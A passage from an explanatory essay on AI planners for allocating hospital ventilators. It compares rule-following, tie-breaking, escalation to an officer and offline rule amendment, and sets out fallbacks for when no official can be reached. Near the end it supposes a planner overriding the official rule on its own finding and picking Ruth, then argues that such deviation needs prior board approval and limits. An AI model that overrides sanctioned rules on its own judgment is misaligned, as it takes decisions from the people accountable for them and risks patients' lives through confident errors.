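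The last design keeps learned values out of live decisions. The planner applies the official rule, so Ida gets the ventilator tonight. Separately, a model analyses outcomes and past exceptions, finds that the clotting test predicts death, and drafts an amendment. It simulates who would gain and lose, and adds survey evidence on questions of value, such as whether age should break ties. Officials adopt, change or reject the draft. They publish any new version with its date, and the planner then applies it.

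This design gives the people with authority the most control, but patients can die because of the delay. If the amendment takes eight weeks and the hospital allocates ten ventilators a week to such patients, 80 decisions will follow the faulty score. AI could cut the analysis to hours, and most of the remaining delay would then be consultation and approval. An emergency amendment that expires automatically would shorten those steps too, though hurried officials might sign a draft they have not examined.

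| Design | Who gets the ventilator | Who decides | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | Tom | The board sets the tiers, and learned values pick within them | Patients removed by the limit, model scores |
| Ties only | Ida | The board, through its rule | Severity scores, any tie and how the model broke it |
| Escalation | Ruth, if the officer trusts the clotting test | The triage officer | The official order, the alarm, the officer's reason |
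| Offline amendment | Ida now, and patients like Ruth later | The board, before and after the change | The draft, its evidence, the vote |

A hospital can escalate a case the rule did not foresee to an officer and amend the rule later. The officer decides how to handle the current patients and records her reasons, which become evidence for changing the rule.

### When no official can be reached

Escalation fails if the alarm goes off at three in the morning and the officer does not answer. The hospital could copy the Lung Review Board and treat silence as approval, but if all three patients' doctors had asked for an exception, it would have to approve three requests for the same ventilator.

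Following the official order is the natural fallback and usually right, because most alarms will be false. It is harder to defend once a comparison of predicted and actual deaths has shown that the score does not work. If the score is unrelated to survival, ranking by it saves no more lives on average than drawing lots. In this example a lottery would do better, partly because Ida happens to have the worst chance of survival of the three patients, 30% against an average of 50%. A lottery also gives each patient an equal chance of being chosen, which a meaningless score does not.

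A capable planner might work out on its own that the clotting test matters and choose Ruth. That would be the best result here, but the hospital could not know in advance whether such a choice was an insight or a confident mistake like Delphi's. If the hospital wants the planner to act on its own findings, its board should say so beforehand and set limits, such as requiring data from a minimum number of patients to support any new predictor.

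The hospital should therefore write its fallback into the rule. For instance, the planner could keep to the official order if an alarm reports an unknown diagnosis, and draw lots if a comparison of deaths fails. In both cases it would keep calling deputies and mark the decision as unreviewed. An officer could review the case in the morning, and staff could give the ventilator to someone else if the patient had clearly deteriorated by the end of the trial period. Surgeons cannot take back a transplanted kidney, so an organ network needs enough officials on call that it hardly ever has to use the fallback.
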